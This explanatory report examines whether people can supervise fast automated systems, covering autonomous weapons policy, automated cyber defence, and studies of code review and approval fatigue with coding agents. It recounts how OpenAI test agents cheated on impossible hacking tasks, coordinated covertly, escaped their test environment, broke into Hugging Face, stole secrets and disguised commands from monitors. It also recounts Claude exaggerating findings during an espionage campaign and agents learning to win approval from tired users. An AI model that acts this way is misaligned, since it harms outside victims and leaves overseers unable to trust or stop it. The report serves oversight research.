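The same report describes a revised US doctrine on targeting, which officials approved in April without announcing it. The doctrine expects a move from systems in which people start actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", or from in the loop to on the loop. It also says that the speed of future war and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". This is close to Allen and Husain's argument, though the word "may" leaves the decision open. The doctrine also warns against relying too heavily on AI without human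 oversight, and an appendix cautions that automation does not replace human thinking.

Some targeting experts hope that more AI will improve human decisions. In an example given by NDTV, an automated system would check proposed targets against public sites such as Google Maps and flag anything odd for a person to examine. This could help analysts notice a school or a hospital without requiring them to work faster.

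Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon over how far the military use of AI should go. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that people should make the final decision to use force.

In September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. He said the pace of war was changing faster than the process to support it, and pointed to cheap computing and manufacturing. This is mainly an argument for buying drones sooner. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* explains that the command is still a proposal and officials have until October 2027 to prepare a plan for it.

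Supervision seems to be getting less attention than speed. In October the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials in charge of ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that three of the ten did not know whether anyone would monitor their systems continuously after deployment, although people need to be watching a fast system to stop it. Four said that their project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI. The office that helps teach those principles had filled three of its ten authorised positions by February. Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage.

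### What US policy requires

The main US rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. It requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", as NDTV quotes the policy, but doesn't specify what level is appropriate. It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack. An officer might exercise judgment by approving a single shot, or by deciding to switch on a defensive system that then fires by itself.

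The directive defines an operator-supervised autonomous weapon as one whose operators can stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", which is essentially the test for lost control. It also requires a weapon to finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or request further instructions. Most new autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials, but exceptions include supervised systems that defend bases and vehicles with people in them against sudden or massed attacks.

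How well these rules work is hard to judge because the Pentagon has revealed little about which weapons have gone through the review (DefenseScoop, *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, 2026). People also disagree about the directive's definitions. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, favours updating them instead of replacing them.

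In *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, signed on 5 June 2026, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. The deadline was 3 September, but officials were still working on the revision later that month, according to *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, Adevărul's Romanian account of the Washington Post's reporting. Until they issue it, the 2023 text remains the policy.

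### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

No treaty specifically limits autonomous weapons, and governments spent much of 2026 arguing about whether to negotiate one. A draft discussed in Geneva in September would have required a person to check military targets identified by AI before an attack. Adevărul reports that US and Russian delegates had this requirement and another, that the weapons work predictably, removed during about 15 hours of bargaining on the last day. The two delegations had about ten lawyers each and proposed changes too quickly for smaller delegations to respond.

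The removed provision would have helped prevent machine targeting without a human check, but it might not have stopped people from approving targets as a formality. A 20-second look at a name could count as a check unless the provision also specified what the person must be able to examine.

In November, countries met again to review the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the 1980 treaty under which the talks take place. About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Some delegations objected even to the word "negotiate". AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that the countries settled for a promise to "elaborate" a possible agreement by 2028, without committing to make it binding. The convention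 works by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block an agreement.

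## Can people stay in charge of automated cyber attack and defence?

Companies already let security software act against intruders without a person's approval, while governments are still arguing about whether weapons may fire without it. The software can stop a suspicious program, lock a user's account or cut a computer off from the network before anyone reads the alert. The usual justification is that attackers move too fast for people to respond.

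### How fast do attackers move?

An intruder usually starts with a single computer, for example by tricking an employee into running a malicious file. That computer rarely holds what the intruder wants, so the intruder then tries to spread to others, which security firms call breaking out. Defenders want to act before the breakout, when they have one machine to clean instead of hundreds.

Reported times of 22 and 27 seconds seem to leave people no chance to intervene, but the 27 seconds is the fastest breakout that CrowdStrike (2026), an American security company, has observed. The average for criminal groups in 2025 was 29 minutes, about 64 times as long. CrowdStrike describes this as a 65% increase in speed since 2024, which implies an average of about 48 minutes that year. In one intrusion, the attackers began copying data out within four minutes of getting in.

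Some criminal groups specialise in breaking into networks and then pass the access to a second group, which may encrypt the victim's files and demand a ransom. In cases investigated by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, the median time between the break-in and this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025 (Kutscher, 2026, *M-Trends 2026*). The 22-second figure doesn't measure how fast an attacker spreads through the network.

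A change in how the two groups work together explains much of the fall. The first group used to sell its access on underground markets, but now it often installs the second group's tools during the break-in. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) says the second group can then use the access when it chooses. In a case described in Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026), the second group began hands-on activity about 70 minutes after the infection. Only 9% of Mandiant's investigations in 2025 involved a hand-off.

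The 22-second figure is typical of hand-offs but not of attacks, and 27 seconds is an extreme. The 29-minute average breakout time is a better guide for defenders. It is close to the half hour that British nuclear regulators tell designers to allow before relying on operators. A security team that is awake, sees the alert at once and has permission to act might stop an average breakout, but would miss many of the faster ones. CrowdStrike sells protection against these attacks, so it has an interest in alarming figures, and its average covers only the intrusions it observed.

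Many intruders also work slowly. In Mandiant's 2025 cases, intruders went undetected for a median of 14 days, up from 11 the year before. In espionage cases, the median was 122 days. An automatic response can't help until something detects the intruder. CrowdStrike and Mandiant also disagree about the role of AI. CrowdStrike says AI accelerated attacks in 2025, while Mandiant blames the vast majority of successful intrusions on human and systemic failures.

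The volume of leads is a stronger argument for automation than the need for speed. According to Security Management's *Artificial Intelligence Is the Weapon and the Target, CrowdStrike Report Finds* (2026), CrowdStrike's threat hunters identify more than 14 million leads a day. These result in about 36,000 customer notifications a year, or one for roughly every 142,000 leads. If a person spent 30 seconds on each lead, CrowdStrike would need about 14,600 people working eight-hour shifts every day, so machines have to do most of the sorting even if the attackers are slow.

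### Which responses can run without a person?

Software can sort alerts without acting on them. Security teams generally grade their responses by how much disruption each would cause if the alert were false. The details vary between organisations, but a typical scheme looks like this:

| Response | Cost if the alert is false | Who usually authorises it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Send an alert | A few minutes of an analyst's time | Software, automatically |
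| Block a file or stop a program | One program fails | Software, under rules that the security team has approved |
| Isolate a machine or lock an account | One person can't work, or one server goes offline | Software for ordinary laptops, an analyst for important servers |
| Cancel shared passwords or shut down a service | Many people lose access | The head of the response team, with the service's owner |
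| Disconnect or reconfigure a whole network | The organisation may stop working | Senior management |

Isolating a machine is a popular automatic response because it is easy to reverse. The machine usually keeps a connection to the security team, so an analyst can inspect it remotely and reconnect it within minutes if nothing is wrong. The software gives the slower human loop time to respond, as the fast reserves do on the electricity grid.

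A simple comparison shows why the same alert might justify isolating a laptop but not shutting down a network. Acting at once is worthwhile if

chance the attack is real × damage prevented > chance of a false alarm × cost of the interruption.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that isolating a laptop by mistake costs $100 and isolating it during a real attack prevents $100,000 of damage. Isolation is then worthwhile if the chance of a real attack is above about 0.1%. If shutting down the whole network by mistake costs $1 million and shutting it down during a real attack prevents $5 million of damage, the chance must be above about 17%. An analyst who spends ten minutes checking may be able to estimate a much higher or lower chance of attack, but the attacker also gets ten more minutes.

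Mandiant advises security teams to treat even routine malware alerts as urgent, because a minor infection may already have given a second group access. This makes sense when the first group hands over access quickly, but it also increases the number of urgent alerts and therefore the pressure to let software respond first.

The comparison also treats each alert separately, which can be a serious mistake. If a faulty rule isolates one laptop, it may also isolate 10,000 others that run the same software. A security team that lets software isolate single laptops may have unintentionally authorised something close to a network shutdown.

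### The faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024

Defensive software needs frequent updates to recognise new kinds of attack. Kutscher estimates that in 2025 attackers began exploiting newly found flaws an average of seven days before a patch was available. Until a patch arrives, a security company can send out new rules that help its software recognise the attack, and has good reason to do so quickly.

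CrowdStrike's Falcon software runs deep inside Windows, where it can watch and block other programs. In 2024 the company was sending it small files of detection rules, sometimes several times a day. CrowdStrike tested changes to the software itself in stages, but it sent these files to customers' machines all at once.

On 19 July 2024, one of CrowdStrike's files caused one of the largest computer outages in history. According to the company's review, the file went out at 04:09 UTC with rules that expected 21 inputs, but the software supplied only 20. Windows crashed when the software tried to read the missing input. An automatic checker should have rejected the file, but it also had a bug. Engineers withdrew the file at 05:27, 78 minutes after its release.

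Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million Windows machines crashed, less than 1% of those in use. That is an average of about 109,000 for each minute the file was available.

People responded fairly quickly to an unfamiliar fault, in 78 minutes, but the correction protected only the machines that had not yet loaded the file. Most of the crashed machines could not stay on long enough to receive it, so somebody had to start each one in a recovery mode and delete the file by hand. If that took 15 minutes per machine, repairing all of them would have taken about 2.1 million hours of work.

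CrowdStrike reported that about 97% of its Windows installations were running again by 25 July and about 99% by 29 July, ten days after the update. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights in the first five days. The harm came from a defence that could change millions of machines faster than its makers could notice a mistake, and no attacker was involved.

CrowdStrike has since begun releasing these files in stages. If it had sent this one to 1% of the affected machines and waited an hour, about 85,000 machines would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. But when a file is good, staging makes the other customers wait an hour longer for protection. That hour could matter a great deal to a customer under attack, because the typical breakout time is 29 minutes. Still, few customers are likely to face that attack in that hour, whereas a bad file can crash every machine that receives it.

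### An espionage campaign with four to six human decisions

Attackers also have to decide how much to leave to machines. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic reported that the group used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations and got into a few of them. It estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six critical points in each operation.

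People chose the targets. They also approved the move from scouting a network to attacking it, the use of stolen passwords to get further into it, and the final choice of data to take. At its busiest, the AI made thousands of requests, often several per second.

The operators made few decisions, but they kept control of the ones that mattered most to them. In Hollnagel's model, they did the targeting and part of the monitoring, and left the faster layers to the machine. The agent waited for their approval at these points, so they could still direct the operation even though the agent acted quickly in between.

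The same arrangement may be riskier for a defender. Claude sometimes exaggerated what it had found or claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, so the attackers had to check its results. An attacker loses little when a stolen password fails and can try another, but a defender who acts on a false finding may shut down part of their own organisation.

The number of human decisions is a rough estimate from Anthropic, the only source for it. Security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little technical evidence for others to check its account. The attackers supervised the campaign quickly compared with how long Anthropic took to investigate it. Anthropic needed ten days to work out how far the campaign extended, although it banned accounts as it found them.

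### How people responded to the OpenAI agents

In the most serious case so far, the agents' supervisors did not want any attack. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. To measure what the models could do, OpenAI had given the agents hacking exercises from a test called ExploitGym, in a closed environment with some of the usual safeguards off. Some of the exercises were impossible, and many agents began looking for ways to cheat.

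OpenAI's technical report on the incident makes it possible to follow what its staff noticed and decided.

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What they did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About 26 May | An internal OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | Testing continued |
| 27 June | A security tool reported a scan of OpenAI's research network, and on-call staff traced it to an ExploitGym run | They advised that the run did not need to stop |
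| 5 July | After an outage late on 4 July, staff found that agents had taken control of a shared software service | They took the service offline, cancelled passwords and rebuilt it |
| 7 July | The repairs were in place | OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations |
| 11–13 July | Agents were inside Hugging Face's systems, and its security team detected an intrusion | Hugging Face cut off the intruder's network access |
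| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced the intrusion | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was safe |
| 19 July | At 12:03 UTC a security tool reported unusual activity inside OpenAI | At 17:37 staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords among files the agents had stored | It contacted Hugging Face and discovered the link |

Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI realised almost by accident that its own agents were probably responsible for the intrusion. It made the connection only after asking Hugging Face to cancel the stolen passwords, two of which Hugging Face had already cancelled because of the intrusion. By then, the intrusion had been over for a week.

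Hugging Face later recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes its summary, which dates the first to 02:28 UTC on 9 July and the last to 14:14 on 13 July. That is just under 108 hours, so the agents took an average of one recorded action every 22 seconds. (The match with Mandiant's 22 seconds is a coincidence.)

The agent's pace varied a lot from day to day. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), Hugging Face recovered 1,135 actions from 10 July, or one every 76 seconds, and 7,677 from 11 July, or one every 11 seconds. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the 17,600 actions failed, but failures do little to slow an agent that can try again within seconds.

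### Why didn't OpenAI stop the agents sooner?

Speed was not the main problem before the intrusion. OpenAI's staff had two weeks between the alert of 27 June and the first theft of data from Hugging Face on 11 July, and more than six weeks from the first observation in May. Even after the evaluations resumed and the agents got back onto the internet early on 8 July, about three days passed before they reached Hugging Face's data. One action every 22 seconds is also slower than an ordinary coding agent's pace.

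Speed mattered more on 19 July, when the agents were attacking OpenAI's own systems. Five hours and 34 minutes passed between the alert and the first attempts to stop the runs. In that time the agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and created an administrator account.

OpenAI took longer still to stop everything. It had blocked new ExploitGym runs by 20 July and reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work with the main model's family, but it found another version running on 29 July. It is now building a tool to find and halt evaluations across the company, which suggests that it had no adequate one in July. Knight Capital had the same problem with its router in 2012.

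There was too much activity for people to follow. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied the incident for the research organisations METR and Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through one message board between 8 and 13 July, or roughly one every six or seven seconds. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack. One person spending 30 seconds on each message or file would have needed about 73 eight-hour days to read them all.

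Staff did not need to read 70,000 messages to know that something was wrong. When on-call staff investigated the alert of 27 June, they found that the agents were using the shared service both as an earlier message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The staff understood much of the problem, and the failure came in deciding what to do next.

Their advice had some justification, because an agent in a hacking test is likely to scan networks, so a scan is weak evidence that anything has gone wrong. Outsiders also can't judge how unreasonable it was to continue without knowing how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless. But pausing an internal test costs little compared with an attack on another company. If, to use invented figures again, a pause costs $50,000 and an attack costs $10 million, pausing is worthwhile when the chance of an attack is above about 0.5%.

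OpenAI's staff reacted more strongly on 5 July, but mainly to the damage to the shared service. They closed the holes they knew about, reported one to the service's maker and restarted the tests two days later. They had correctly diagnosed a software fault but had not dealt with what led the agents to exploit it. The agents still had impossible tasks and had learned to look for ways around them, and they found another route within about a day. In its report, OpenAI acknowledges that this kind of behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident.

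Poor escalation made the misjudgement harder to correct. An internal team had seen message-board activity in May, and on-call staff found it again on 27 June. But OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board, or did not understand its significance, when they handled the outage in early July. The people with authority to stop the tests therefore lacked information that other staff had.

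The weaker airline crews in the study by Woltjer and colleagues failed in much the same way. A faster alarm would not have been enough, because people also received the alert of 27 June and let the run continue. OpenAI says its current automated monitors would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. It has since said it will define more clearly who may pause or end such work, and it now expects a pause if staff cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes.

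Most of the evidence about these decisions comes from OpenAI itself. Wijk and colleagues did not examine the company's investigation or response, which were outside the scope of their work. OpenAI admits that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. This admission is fairly credible because it is against the company's interest, but the report does not explain in detail why the on-call staff gave the advice they did.

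### Was Hugging Face too slow?

Hugging Face, which did not control the tests, had much less warning. The agents first obtained data from its production systems at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July. They first ran commands there that afternoon and had administrator access to several groups of machines in under 13 hours. The last recorded action came on Monday afternoon, almost 58 hours after the first theft of data.

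Thirteen hours is still much longer than the average criminal breakout, so a responder who received a clear warning on Saturday might well have limited the damage. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits an AI system with detecting the attack by linking separate warning signs. According to the company's later timeline, as summarised by noze, however, several security tools had produced signals, but the alerts were not given high enough priority, so nobody saw the full extent of the attack while it was happening.

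Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The weekend may have mattered at OpenAI too, since the alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all fell on a Saturday or Sunday. Fewer people are usually watching at weekends, while automated attacks continue at the same rate.

The company emphasises the attack's speed and volume. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) quotes its conclusion that "machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders". A human attacker could have found the same weaknesses, but would have tried fewer routes and taken longer to replace those that failed. This describes the attack fairly and explains why the defenders had hours instead of days or weeks, but it doesn't show that only a machine could have responded in time.

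The harm was also smaller than it might have been. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently connected with the hacking tests. Fortune quotes a Hugging Face employee who noticed that the agent had made every destructive request to the cloud provider in a mode that simulates the action without carrying it out. By contrast, Mandiant describes ransomware groups that look for a victim's backups and delete them. A defender who takes 58 hours to respond to such a group may have no backups left to restore from.

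### Why Hugging Face needed AI to reconstruct the attack

After the attack, Hugging Face had to find out which systems the agents had entered and which passwords they had taken. The company could not safely declare the attack over until it knew this, because one missed password might have let the intruder back in.

Reading 17,600 actions at 30 seconds each would take one person about 147 hours, and much of the traffic couldn't simply be read because the agents had split it up, compressed it and disguised it. According to noze, a plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that investigators eventually recovered.

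Hugging Face therefore used AI agents to go through the log. The agents put the events in order, listed the passwords involved and separated real damage from decoy activity. The company says this took hours rather than the usual days. It is an AI company and has not published a comparison with a human team, but the claim is plausible given the amount of material.

Safety filters also delayed the investigation. Hugging Face first tried commercial AI models, but their filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the stolen passwords in-house. Hugging Face now advises other defenders to choose and test such a model before they need it.

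Wijk and colleagues faced the same problem of scale. They had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 extremely long transcripts of agents' reasoning and actions, so they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as "often-unreliable". They found that the agents under investigation had successfully disguised some of their commands in roughly 7% of the transcripts evaluated, though only on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its automated graders and monitors rely on. The two statements may refer to different records, but an outsider can't easily check.

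Even a good reconstruction left the agents' purpose uncertain. Hugging Face could see what the agents had done but not why, and concluded that they had wanted to steal the test answers. Wijk and colleagues, who had access to the agents' reasoning, concluded that the main aim was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

Hugging Face also could not tell from its logs who was responsible. When it announced the intrusion on 16 July, it did not know which model the agents ran on. It found out four days later, and only because OpenAI called about the passwords. Schneier argues that if the model had come from a Chinese company, the attack would have caused an international crisis. A government in Hugging Face's position might have had to choose a response during those four days without knowing whether anyone had ordered the attack.

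## What do people do when AI agents work faster than they can check?

After agents broke into Hugging Face, investigators went back over the agents' actions, but most agent work is routine and nobody investigates it afterwards. Researchers have begun to measure how people supervise this routine work, mainly in software development, where each change leaves a record of who reviewed it.

### A company that doubled its output

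Programmers usually change shared software through a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues can read, comment on and approve before somebody merges it into the main code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026, using a panel of 802 developers. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year, and the company put no limit on their use of AI coding tools. By the end of the study, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored, up from almost none.

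The average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests in April 2026, 2.09 times the early-2025 figure of 21.2. He et al. attribute a roughly 1.46-fold increase to AI, based on a comparison of developers who adopted the tools with colleagues whose use did not change in the same months. The size of this effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start. Reviewers had to handle the whole increase, whatever its cause. The company's total pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 while its pool of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled.

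| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Only a silent human approval | About 50% | About 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The median reviewer kept writing about three reviews with comments a month, while their approvals without comments roughly doubled. The capacity for detailed human review seems to have been nearly fixed, so the extra work didn't get it. If 11% of pull requests had no human review at the old volume and 32% had none at 3.1 times that volume, the number without human review grew about ninefold.

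A reviewer who approves a change without comment may still have read it carefully. But detailed review did not get faster. Among pull requests that received a human comment, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from first commit to merge before the increase, at least 114 hours at the peak and about 73 hours in 2026. Company-wide averages can hide a backlog in detailed review because changes that skip it merge quickly.

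### What can flat revert rates show?

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell only from 91% to 85%. The share that undid an earlier change (reverts) fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-authored change was merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature.

This is good evidence against a flood of obviously broken code, which people would presumably have noticed and undone. The merge rate adds little, because the review that decides what to merge had itself changed. The revert rate also depends on people:

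revert rate = share of changes with a fault × share of faults that people notice × share of noticed faults that they fix by reverting.

If 4% of changes have a fault, and people notice half of the faults and revert half of those, the revert rate is 1%. If the share of faulty changes doubles to 8% but people notice only a quarter of the faults, and still revert half of those, the revert rate is still 1%. Developers who have read less of the code may well take longer to notice its faults. A security hole can also go unnoticed for years, and a single disastrous fault would barely change the revert rate.

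Less reassuringly, at April 2026 levels of AI use, the number of bug fixes per developer was 2.6 times as high as before, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. He and colleagues could not tell whether these fixes repaired old faults or new ones. They also sorted pull requests by title, and AI tools write more regular titles than people do, which may explain part of the increase. The data therefore fit either stable quality or a slow build-up of faults. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss defects, incidents and how easy the code is to maintain.

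The company was unusually enthusiastic about AI, but open-source projects also review much AI-written code lightly. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of agent-written pull requests in popular repositories. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79% of the merged pull requests that people had written with AI had no review or comment from anyone else. Maintainers can read a change without recording it, so people did read some of these changes.

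*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public repositories from 224 organisations. The share of pull requests reviewed by another person was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for AI-assisted ones than for others. Weighting the analysis by contributor removed the gap, which suggests that a few very productive people account for much of it. Comments per line on code with no sign of AI use also fell, to about the level for AI-assisted code. Some of that code was probably AI-written too, but the decline also fits reviewers having less time for every review.

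### Do experienced users approve more and interrupt less?

Code review happens after an agent finishes a piece of work, but users can also approve individual actions or interrupt the agent while it is running. Anthropic found that more experienced users of Claude Code approve actions automatically more often and also interrupt more often. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for those with around 750 sessions. Users with about ten sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, compared with around 9% for more experienced users.

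Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users who still get permission prompts approve 97% of them. That rate doesn't prove users are careless, because most commands are harmless and a careful user would approve most of them too. Users push back more on larger questions, rejecting 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval.

To find out whether people notice a bad command, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one prompt. The command never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts.

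The testers were working on a made-up project with nothing at stake, so they may have been less careful than people working on their own code. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomly assigned the number of earlier prompts. If it didn't, some of the fall could come from hasty testers who had clicked through more prompts. Anthropic also published these figures to support replacing most prompts with an automated checker, so it had an interest in the result.

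People did better in a smaller randomised experiment, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). Participants in its human-in-the-loop group stopped 60% of the overreaching actions they saw in prompts, approving 96 of 238. The two experiments used different tasks and actions, and their catch rates of 13.6% and 60% are too far apart for either to be treated as the normal human rate.

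Many users avoid permission prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have either used the mode that bypasses permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start in the bypass mode.

### Supervising agents in a biology laboratory

Usage data can show that somebody approved an action but not what they understood about it. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, describes fieldwork with a computational biology team that tests agents, including Claude Code and Codex, on ordinary laboratory tasks. The report distinguishes three ways of supervising an agent: auditing its work afterwards, monitoring it while it runs, and steering it with instructions and limits beforehand.

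A task about fruit flies shows why auditing is useful. An agent had to compare how fast a group of flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. That fly's speed happened to be close to the group's average, so the answer fell within the permitted error and passed. The team discovered the mistake only when it examined how the agent had reached the answer.

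Checking only the result therefore missed the faulty method, and checking the method takes much longer. Passi and Singh give the example of Magentic-One, a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. At 240 words a minute, a user would need half an hour just to read the 7,230-word log.

The lead researcher monitored the work with a simple graph. The task was to label when a fly's leg was on the ground or in the air. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so the two lines on the graph should rise and fall in turn, and he could see at a glance if they didn't. But the graph could still look right if the agent made a mistake in moving data between Python and MATLAB. Python counts from zero and MATLAB from one, so the mistake would put every label off by one video frame, and the code would run without an error.

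The team also argued about steering, particularly how much of the method to put in the agent's instructions. In a small trial, the agent did slightly worse with brief instructions that left it to work out the method. Detailed instructions made the run more expensive, and the project's supervisor worried that they would "smuggle a solution" into what was meant to be a test. An ordinary user wouldn't mind giving away the solution, but writing detailed instructions would take up much of the time that delegation was supposed to save. Steering also can't rule out mistakes that nobody has thought of.

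The evidence comes from one team, and Passi and Singh don't measure how often each method fails. The team also didn't watch its agents continuously, so the graph is an example of a quick check that could be used during a run, but it is little evidence about hours of live supervision. The cases are still useful because speed was not the main difficulty. A slower agent could have made the same mistakes, and finding them took someone who knew how to analyse fly movement.

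### Why does review get thinner?

Approval fatigue has the most direct evidence from AI agents. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes it as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve. The fall from 17% to 5% among the testers fits this description. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, with some overlap, the user had approved a prompt that didn't explain what would happen. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the script run. The reports cover only failures, so they can't show how often people approve actions that cause no harm.

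People can repeatedly approve an agent's requests for reasons other than fatigue. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, suggests that they may do so out of habit or a need to keep working. A user with a deadline may approve a request despite knowing that it deserves more attention.

Over-trust, or automation bias, means accepting a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. Much of the evidence comes from older automation, such as autopilots in flight simulators, and from AI that gives advice. There is less evidence from agents. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research by Dhanorkar and colleagues in which experienced developers relied on an agent's plan to predict what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. The company's review data don't point to over-trust,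 though. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, the AI-authored ones were about as likely as the others to get a human review and drew about 9% more comments.

The classic evidence that supervisors disengage and slip into watching passively comes from studies of older automation, including Endsley and Kiris's experiment. For coding agents, Mitchell and colleagues rely largely on developers' own accounts, including complaints that supervision is "stultifying". These accounts make the problem believable but don't show how common it is or how many mistakes it causes.

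Even an alert and sceptical supervisor can have more work than they can check. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, list oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the failures to expect when several agents interact. Their report is a framework for thinking about risks and doesn't measure saturation. The best measurement is probably He and colleagues' finding that commented reviews stayed at about three a month per reviewer while the volume of code tripled. Better-rested reviewers might have done a few more reviews, but not enough to keep up.

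### Does supervising agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the problem goes beyond overload because "oversight degrades the overseer": using agents for a long time wears away the attention, judgement and skill needed to supervise them. Companies may make this worse if they train agents by treating a user's approval as a sign of good work. Agents may then learn to produce the confident summaries and easily skimmed plans that tired users approve most readily. Those users then check even less, which makes their approvals an even poorer guide for the next round of training.

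The paper is a position paper and reports no new experiment. Its claim that adding a person to a process doesn't guarantee supervision is right, and the results from Anthropic's testers strongly support the idea that attention fades within a session. They don't show permanent decline, because a tester who misses a dangerous command after 50 prompts may catch it the next morning. Mitchell and colleagues' evidence for lasting harm comes mostly from older automation, other uses of AI such as essay writing, and users' accounts of themselves. As with skill loss among operators generally, nobody seems to have followed a group of agent supervisors for long enough to see whether they get worse.

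The doubled workload is enough to explain the thinner review in He and colleagues' study, even if every reviewer was as capable as before. The training loop is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues present it as a potential problem and don't document a case in which it has happened. (Passi is also an author of the laboratory study, so the two publications are not independent of each other.)

Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They point out that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen. This difference is real, but users may still adapt by giving up on individual approvals and supervising in some other way.

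### Could fewer approvals mean better supervision?

Anthropic interprets its usage data to mean that beginners approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The company argues that good oversight depends on being able to intervene when it matters, and that requiring approval of every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Between August and December 2025, its own staff went from intervening an average of 5.4 times per session to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

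Simple arithmetic supports part of this argument:

share of dangerous actions stopped = share examined in time × chance of recognising the danger.

A user who clicks through every prompt nominally examines every action, but may recognise only 13.6% of the dangerous ones, as the testers did. Suppose a more selective user recognises 60% of those they examine, as in the smaller experiment. The selective user catches more dangerous actions overall if they examine more than about 23% of them in time. This figure is only an illustration, because the two rates come from different experiments, but it shows that a supervisor can ignore most prompts and still be safer than one who approves them by reflex. The high rejection rate for plans also suggests that people use their judgement when a decision seems worth the effort.

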